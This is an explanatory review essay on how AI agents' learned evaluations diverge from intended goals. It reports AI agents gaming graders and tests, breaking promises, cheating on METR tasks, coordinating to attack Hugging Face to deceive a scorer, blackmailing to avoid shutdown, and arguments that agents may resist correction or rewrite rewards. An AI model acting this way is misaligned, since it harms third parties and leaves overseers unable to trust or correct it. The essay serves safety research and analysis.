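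Ariel and Laban call this failure goal displacement. To detect it, raters ignore every sentence that only offers support, then judge whether the rest is still a complete reply. The researchers wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 scenarios, a hard fact such as an eligibility cutoff made the obvious answer wrong, and in half of these the user was also distressed. The failure rate in the 130 scenarios ranged from zero for five models to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. Six of the seven models in the most capable group failed at most 0.8% of the time, and the seventh, GPT-4o, failed 17%. In scenarios with neither a hard fact nor distress, the failure rate across all models was 0.7%.

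A fast evaluation could produce this pattern if signs of distress, or an unwelcome fact, made a warm reply more likely regardless of what the user needed. In CoinRun, the proxy failed only after the coin was moved, but Ariel and Laban argue that goal displacement doesn't require a distribution shift, because surface features of the question are enough to trigger the proxy.

The models may instead misjudge whether a user wants information or comfort. This would better explain the opposite error, which a general preference for warmth would not cause. Mistral 7B offered unrequested solutions in 41.9% of 35 other scenarios where the user wanted only comfort. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 22.9%, though it never failed in the 130 scenarios that called for practical help.

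Reward also does not seem to have caused the problem in OLMo-2, a family of open models that Ariel and Laban followed through training. In scenarios with both a hard fact and distress, the version trained only to predict text failed 52.3% of the time. The rate was still 52.3% after the model learned to imitate example replies, and it fell to 13.8% after training on preferences between replies. The first version had never received a reward for warmth, though it may have failed partly because it had not learned to answer questions properly. This result relies mainly on scores from two language models, which agreed only moderately with independent human raters about displacement.

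The comparison of 18 models is more reliable because people scored every reply. The two researchers did the scoring without knowing which model had written each reply, and outside raters largely agreed with them on a sample of 191. However, the researchers also wrote the scenarios, and they tested only first replies in English.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Telling a model what its grader will reward is a poor test of reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognize the test. In one transcript, a model chose to follow the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its answer alone would have looked like loyalty to the user.

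Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed models' beliefs through further training. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred behavior A, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite behavior B. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

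grader gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. A model with a fixed habit has a gap near zero, because both copies do A equally often. Both sets of documents discuss A and B, so most of the effect of simply mentioning them should cancel.

The team applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They began with trivial coding-style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap tended to grow as training continued. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little.

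The same method can test honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

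In each case, the documents implied that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. When the documents implied that leadership wanted the task completed and the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time. The checkpoint's belief about the grader predicted its behavior better than its belief about what its developers wanted, even when doing what the grader rewarded meant being more honest.

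A fixed habit of completing tasks cannot explain a difference of 78 points. The result is also relevant to Turner's claim that reward is not usually an agent's goal, although that claim did not cover agents of this kind. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to favor tracking the grader because this scores well in many kinds of task. Turner had allowed for this possibility. A learned disposition may therefore still be involved, but it would favor thoughts about the grader rather than any particular shortcut.

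An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, does not always show when its actions are aimed at a grader. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about a grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. On one coding feature, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed much less. The paper also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts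 unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting, which rewords the training instructions so that they come closer to asking for the rewarded behavior, is a partial remedy, but training with it can still lead to bad generalization.

The o3 results come from unfinished models without safety training, so they do not measure how often the released product would break a promise. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. A large gap does not show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes an attempt to settle this by questioning a model, but almost any mention of reward led the model to speculate at length about what the questioners wanted it to think. That speculation could support nearly any interpretation.

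### Cheating on a test of ability

Shortcuts can also make it hard to tell how capable an agent is. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

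METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
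| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same model and tasks, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. Scoring it as success treats finding an answer as proof that the model could work it out. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

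These results are consistent with a learned preference for whatever raises a score, but they do not establish one. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks also affect cheating rates. The total number of cheating attempts also does not show whether a model realized that the task ruled out the method it used.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

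### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Each task requires an agent to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

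The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. They spent days trying to deceive the scorer about this, although OpenAI had not implemented the check and the flags they already had would have passed.

METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR's explanation fits the later stages better, because OpenAI also reports that most agents already had the correct flag.

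#### A learned pull towards scores

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* provides some evidence for a learned disposition. The company reviewed earlier training and found that cheating and attempts to probe the computing environment had increased during runs that contributed to the main model involved in the incident. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

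These rewards could have strengthened a general tendency to look for a way around any obstacle. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed, and a rise in cheating during training does not prove that this rise caused the later attack. A habit of taking available answers does not explain why agents continued after they had the flags. They continued because of what they believed about the scorer, which is closer to reward-seeking.

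#### A mistaken belief and an impossible task

The attack was partly a mistake, because the agents were wrong about the scorer. But if they had known the truth, they could have submitted the flags and passed without solving the tasks. Their false belief helps explain how far they went, but not why they tried to satisfy the scorer instead of reporting that they could not do the work.

Many tasks were probably impossible. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason for longer could be more likely to join the board. Persistence is useful when a task has a solution, but an agent that never gives up on an impossible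 task will eventually try methods it would not have considered at first.

Misunderstanding the task's limits does not fully explain why agents joined the attack, because some wrote that Hugging Face was probably outside the intended scope and joined anyway. Others noticed the same thing and refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

#### The influence of other agents

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather information or access for the group. This behavior is hard to describe as pursuing their own scores. In one case, an agent paused because it had no authorization to attack a real system. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

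In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions from one of its products. Those instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds. Any tendency to pursue high scores was therefore too weak to override clear limits in most cases.

The incident is good evidence that the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and weaker evidence about how they acquired that aim. METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, although those agents were often unreliable. They inferred the attacking agents' motives mainly from what those agents wrote. Nobody could rerun the July attack with agents that knew how the scorer worked, whereas Højmark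 and colleagues could change a model's belief about its grader and measure the effect.

### Understanding what people mean

Older worries about AI often involved a machine that follows instructions too literally because it does not understand what people want. Language models usually do understand, so the problem may seem to have gone away.

An agent can know the intended goal without acting on it. It knows the goal if it can predict or describe what people want, but it acts on the goal only if that knowledge influences its choices. Højmark and colleagues describe a late checkpoint that was asked to generate a random odd number. A stray block of text implied that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model returned 4, even though it understood the word "odd". The agents that recognized Hugging Face as out of scope and attacked it anyway also failed to act on what they knew.

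A language-model agent's knowledge of what people want can have little effect on which step it takes. The same is true of Byrnes's planning agent when its critic gives no weight to objections from the agent's designers.

Some failures are of a different kind. GPT-4o-mini failed in 52.3% of Ariel and Laban's scenarios in which the user was not distressed and a hard fact ruled out their plan. The model may have missed the fact, or identified it and encouraged the user anyway. Asking the model separately whether the plan is possible could help distinguish these explanations. If it answers correctly but encourages a user with the same plan, the failure is in how it uses the fact when responding to the user.

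Clear instructions can still restrain an agent that understands them, as OpenAI's experiments with its product settings suggest, and some agents refused to join the attack because they recognized what it was. But understanding also makes tests harder to interpret, because a model that knows what its evaluators hope to see can produce it for that reason alone. OpenAI reports in a post on situational awareness that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

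### Teaching reasons as well as actions

If a model already has accurate information about what people want, training has to make that information guide its choices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried several ways to do this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

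Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the bad behavior. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have generalized badly from other training. Safety training might also have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on patterns from the text it first learned to predict. The team now thinks this gap is largely responsible. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model used no tools. Anthropic's shorter post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that repeating the alignment training on a small scale reduced the bad behavior only slightly before progress stopped.

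On this account, the model was continuing a dramatic story about an AI, which would explain the blackmail without a learned pull towards reward. Two findings support this account. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And when the team trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, misconduct in the tests fell, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail or similar temptations.

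The most informative experiments compared training on good actions with training on good reasons. The researchers generated dilemmas similar to those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. They then used instructions that led the assistant to also discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

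| Additional training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant resists and explains its values, similar amount | About 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every transcript behind the 15% result showed the right action in a situation very like the test, yet training on them had only a modest effect. An assistant might decline blackmail because it respects people, because it overlooked the opportunity, or because the plan seemed unlikely to work. The action alone is consistent with all three reasons, much as reaching the end of a CoinRun level was consistent with both "get the coin" and "go right". Including an explanation of the action in training provides more information about which consideration should matter.

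The team also tried using Claude's preference model, a reward model trained on choices between responses, to select the transcripts, but this worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about proper conduct in such situations. This is one of the clearest examples of a fast evaluation failing in a language-model system, because a separate model produced a score that was a poor guide to unfamiliar cases.

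The advice data is the best evidence that the improvement can carry over to new situations. In those conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the tests the assistant itself has to act. The model trained on this data also did better in a broader assessment of its behavior than models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

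It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each draft reply to match a relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways at once. The reasons were also explanations addressed to the user, since the training data contained no private reasoning. A model could learn to give such explanations without being guided by them, though the change in its actions makes it less likely that this is all the model learned.

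Reward-seeking is another possible explanation for good behavior after safety training. A model might learn that graders like ethical conduct and behave well only where it expects to be graded. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging but does not rule out reward-seeking. A more direct test would be to give two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

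Varied training also helped. When the team added tool descriptions to some of its existing safety conversations, misconduct in the tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request. In another experiment, training on fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

OpenAI's plans after the July incident focus more on what training rewards. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives agents an acceptable option when a task is impossible. A reward-seeking agent, however, may learn to stop only when a grader seems to be checking for that.

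Neither approach has yet eliminated such failures across the industry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers.

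## Whether the divergence leads to serious harm

An evaluation can diverge from the intended goal without doing much damage. The mouse that ran to the wrong corner of its maze only missed the cheese. The conclusion that divergence is dangerous rests on a longer argument:

1. Capable agents must use fast evaluation, because they can rarely work out all the consequences of their actions.
2. Training or programming forms that evaluation in a limited range of situations.
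3. Outside that range, the evaluation will diverge from the intended goal, as it did in CoinRun, though some language models kept to the goal after equally ambiguous training.
4. The agent will then act competently on the faulty evaluation, which is not true of every error, since KataGo's misjudgments only made it lose.
5. Nothing will correct the agent in time.
6. The result will be seriously harmful.

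The argument needs all six premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only a 26% chance. The claims about correction and harm are the least settled. They are connected because harm has longer to build up when nobody corrects the agent.

### How optimization drains what a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical model of how a proxy can cause harm. A person cares about several features of the world, which they call attributes, and more of any attribute is better. A robot gets a proxy that counts only some of them. The model makes three main assumptions:

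- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

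Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

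| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. The designers could easily conclude from the early improvement that the proxy works.

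A drop from 18.8 to 14.1 is not a catastrophe. The main theorem says that the loss can be as large as one likes, provided that any very large change to the world is either impossible or bad, and that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. A simpler example shows why the floor matters. Suppose there are two attributes, a and k, with a + k ≤ 0 and

U = 2 − 2^(−a) − 2^(−k)

Each further gain in a or k adds less utility than the last, and each further loss subtracts more. The best state is a = k = 0, where utility is 0. If the proxy counts only a, the robot reduces k to its minimum. If that minimum is −1, final utility is −0.5. If it is −10, final utility is about −1,022.

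The theorem covers proxies that ignore an attribute completely. If the robot's evaluation instead gave the second term of the loss, 2^(−k), a hundredth of its proper weight, the robot would stop at k = −3.3, where utility is −8.1, however low the floor was. Undervaluing something can therefore be much less harmful than omitting it. CoinRun's critic seemed to give the coin no weight. Language models have at least some information about most things people care about, though they do not always act on it.

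### Competent and incoherent failures

A cleaning robot that breaks down in an unfamiliar office leaves trash on the floor, but one that has learned to clear floors, and can open doors and lift boxes, might throw away a client's files. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that if a planning agent's reward model is biased, better predictions can make the agent better at achieving the wrong goal. In the recommendation example, a system too weak to push revenue and engagement past 5 would have done good without causing harm.

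Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' failures really are. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it chooses the same wrong answer every time, but much of the error is variance if its answers are scattered. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team predicts that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and that AI will less often steadily pursue a wrong goal.

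This is good evidence against assuming that an agent will stay competent at the wrong goal throughout a long task. But an agent with a consistent goal may still produce inconsistent results, because it may try many routes to the same end. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to satisfy a scorer. The commercial models in the experiments were also from 2025. Industrial accidents, too, can kill people. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

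### The case for catastrophic harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small ambiguity in a goal could become disastrous when a very capable agent optimizes for it. Many goals also give an agent reason to preserve itself and gain power. An agent might take control of its own reward mechanism, then protect itself to keep receiving rewards.

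They do not claim to know how likely this is. They base their conclusion on the precautionary principle, which calls for great care when a possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it does not establish that serious harm will follow, and opinion surveys provide little evidence about how the agents would behave.

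Byrnes offers a more specific mechanism in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He responds to David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

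In the agents Byrnes describes, the reward function corrects the critic's judgment of a plan only after the agent has carried it out. For most plans this delay does little harm, but if the plan is to copy the agent to another computer or to rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people avoiding addictive drugs that they would find rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medication that stops the drug from being rewarding. This is good for the person, but if an agent changed its own rewards in a similar way, a programmer who relied on the reward function to control it would lose that control.

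Developers currently deal with bad behavior by switching an agent off, changing its training and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and then fail suddenly, when agents become good enough at planning to treat their programmers' intervention as another obstacle. Silver has suggested that a system could adjust its rewards as soon as people showed distress. Byrnes replies that the agent could force people to look happy, just as it could force them to approve.

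His argument is about agents that do not yet exist in the form he describes. He thinks today's language models are different because they inherit much of their behavior from human text, and he counts their apparent kindness as some evidence in their favor. But he expects that advantage to shrink as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in their training.

### The objection from missing examples

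In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has shown that agents would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent could find power useful without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity.

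A small misalignment would not be enough to cause catastrophe. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad argues that a catastrophic agent would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed everything else. He finds that no known case of goal misgeneralization is nearly this severe, and that many cases involve very simple systems. An agent in a small video game may learn to collect keys for their own sake, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. He expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied situations.

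Thorstad also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Turner and several colleagues. The theorem implies that if an agent's rewards were shuffled among the possible outcomes, staying on would be the best choice at least as often as shutting down, because staying on leaves more outcomes within reach. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, we can predict little about its choice from the number of states. Training also does not assign values at random.

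#### How well the objection holds up

Thorstad's evidence about language models is weak. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave good moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize an atrocity described to it. A stronger test would give an agent a research task and real tools, leave it to discover a harmful shortcut, and record what it did. Anthropic's fictional dilemmas were closer to this, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaved in them.

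The point about simple systems is also weaker now, because the Hugging Face attack, a month after Thorstad's paper, involved highly capable agents and a real company. But those agents were trying to pass an evaluation and did nothing close to trying to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's claim about the degree of misalignment still holds.

Thorstad's opponents can reply that agents have so far been too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the lack of one is not reassuring. If the chance of no catastrophe by now were 99% on the pessimistic view and 100% on the optimistic view, the absence of one would barely favor the optimistic view. However, he is asking for examples of extreme misalignment, not of catastrophe. Even a fairly weak agent could provide an example by consistently giving people's lives no weight in a simulation.

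Byrnes could reply differently, because he expects agents to look safe until they can outmaneuver their programmers. He adds that developers would probably train away any warning signs and believe they had solved the problem. This could be true, but it makes his prediction very hard to test in advance, since both sides expect to see good behavior. The measurable trend in behavior is mixed. A proxy that misled a small Qwen2.5 model mostly did not mislead larger ones, as Thorstad would predict, but o3 became more inclined to follow its grader as training continued.

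Harm can also be serious without being existential. An agent that manages hospital records or an electricity grid could cause deaths by pursuing an ordinary proxy, without seeking power. Thorstad's objection does not apply to this kind of harm, because he is disputing the claim that agents will seek to disempower humanity permanently.

### Monitoring and the speed of change

In the recommendation example, the same proxy helps at first and does harm later, so the result depends on when someone intervenes. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by 0.5 a day. True utility peaks at 20 on the fourth day and is below its starting value by the seventh. Designers who check every day can stop the system near its best point, but those who check once a week will find it has already made things worse. If the system worked ten times as fast, true utility would fall below its starting value in about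 16 hours.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can guarantee improvement under several conditions. The person must choose the attributes that currently matter most for the resources those attributes use. The robot must not waste resources, meaning that it gives up one thing only to gain another. It must also change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first check.

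Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the recommendation example, though, the starting state already uses all the resources, so the system could not improve anything without reducing diversity or well-being. The designers would also need a way to protect the many things they had failed to list.

All of this requires the robot to let people change its proxy, which is what Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable agent would resist.

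### Irreversible mistakes and asking for help

Checking afterwards helps only if people can undo the damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent choosing between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, and it cannot learn by trial and error because its first choice is permanent.

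Most theories of learning allow an agent to make many mistakes as long as they become rarer. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million is improving, since its error rate has dropped from 1% to 0.1%. If each mistake is irreparable, however, the first one is enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step:

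chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

With a 99.9% chance of safety at every step, an agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. They then show how to escape this choice if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and advice carries over between similar situations. In symbols, using advice from situation x′ in situation x may reduce the chance of safety by at most

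L × distance(x, x′)

for some fixed number L. The agent asks when a situation is too far from any in which it has had advice. Over time, it becomes almost as safe as the mentor and asks less and less often.

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn high reward, but its guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret after T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), so the bound per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). With n = 10, halving the bound per step takes about four million times as many steps. The mentor must also be good at avoiding disaster, because the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor.

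### When an agent does not know that it should ask

The guarantee depends on a measure of distance that reflects what matters. If the agent's description of an unfamiliar situation leaves out the important change, the situation will look familiar.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found this problem in CoinRun. They let an agent hand over to an expert program whenever the agent seemed uncertain about its next move. This improved its results, but the agent usually handed over at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view in an unusual place. Handing over at random times worked better, probably because the expert then took over earlier in the level.

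The team next used the test levels to train separate programs to decide when the agent should ask for help. A program given the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A program given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin, so its internal state could not show that the coin had moved. People who supervise such an agent would do better to check it on their own schedule than to wait for it to report a problem.

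Capable language models can represent far more, but they also often fail to ask for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or obscured essential information in 300 database and software tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about it. Guessing almost never worked. The table shows how often models succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

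| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |

Some models were confident in a wrong assumption and did not detect that anything was missing. Others detected the uncertainty but still made the mistake, or asked questions too vague to get a useful answer. Newer models may do better. The team also found that rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions led it to ask better ones and complete more tasks, including tasks of the type it had not trained on.

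Even an agent that notices its uncertainty has to judge how large it is. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the choice in terms of the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of a person's time. An agent should ask when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

If a mistake costs $1,000 and a person's help costs $20, an agent should ask for help whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. An agent that estimates the chance at 1% will go ahead, but if the true chance is 10%, going ahead costs $100 on average, compared with $20 for asking. The paper finds that language models estimate these chances poorly and differ in how willing they are to ask. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves that how well its rule for asking works depends on how accurately the agent estimates its chances of success.

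An agent with a wrong goal may have no reason to ask a person before acting. The cleaning robot whose goal is a clear floor is certain that it should push trash under the sofa. If it can predict that a person would stop it, asking would only lower its score. Better estimates of uncertainty would not solve this problem, because the robot's only mistake may be about what its designers wanted.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent's judgment

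Developers can also limit what an agent can do. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting its knowledge to one field, narrowing its possible actions, or preventing it from planning far ahead. These limits can work even if the agent never notices that its evaluation is wrong. In the example with two attributes, they have the same effect as raising the lowest value k can reach. A robot that can push k no lower than −1 does little damage, even though its proxy ignores k.

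The limits also make agents less useful. Byrnes accepts that rewards covering only the next hour might remove an agent's motive for a long-term plan to gain control. But they would also remove its ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of the reason for building such agents. Companies will therefore be under pressure to relax the limits that protect people most.

Bengio and colleagues propose a second AI system as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that each action proposed by an agent causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. They want this system to explain and predict the world without goals of its own, so that it has no reason to cooperate with a dangerous agent. So far this is mainly a research plan. The guardrail would need to recognize harm in situations that the agent misjudges, and it would add little protection if it had learned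 the same proxy as the agent.

Any limit on an agent's actions must hold even when the agent looks for a way around it, and the isolation in OpenAI's July evaluation did not.
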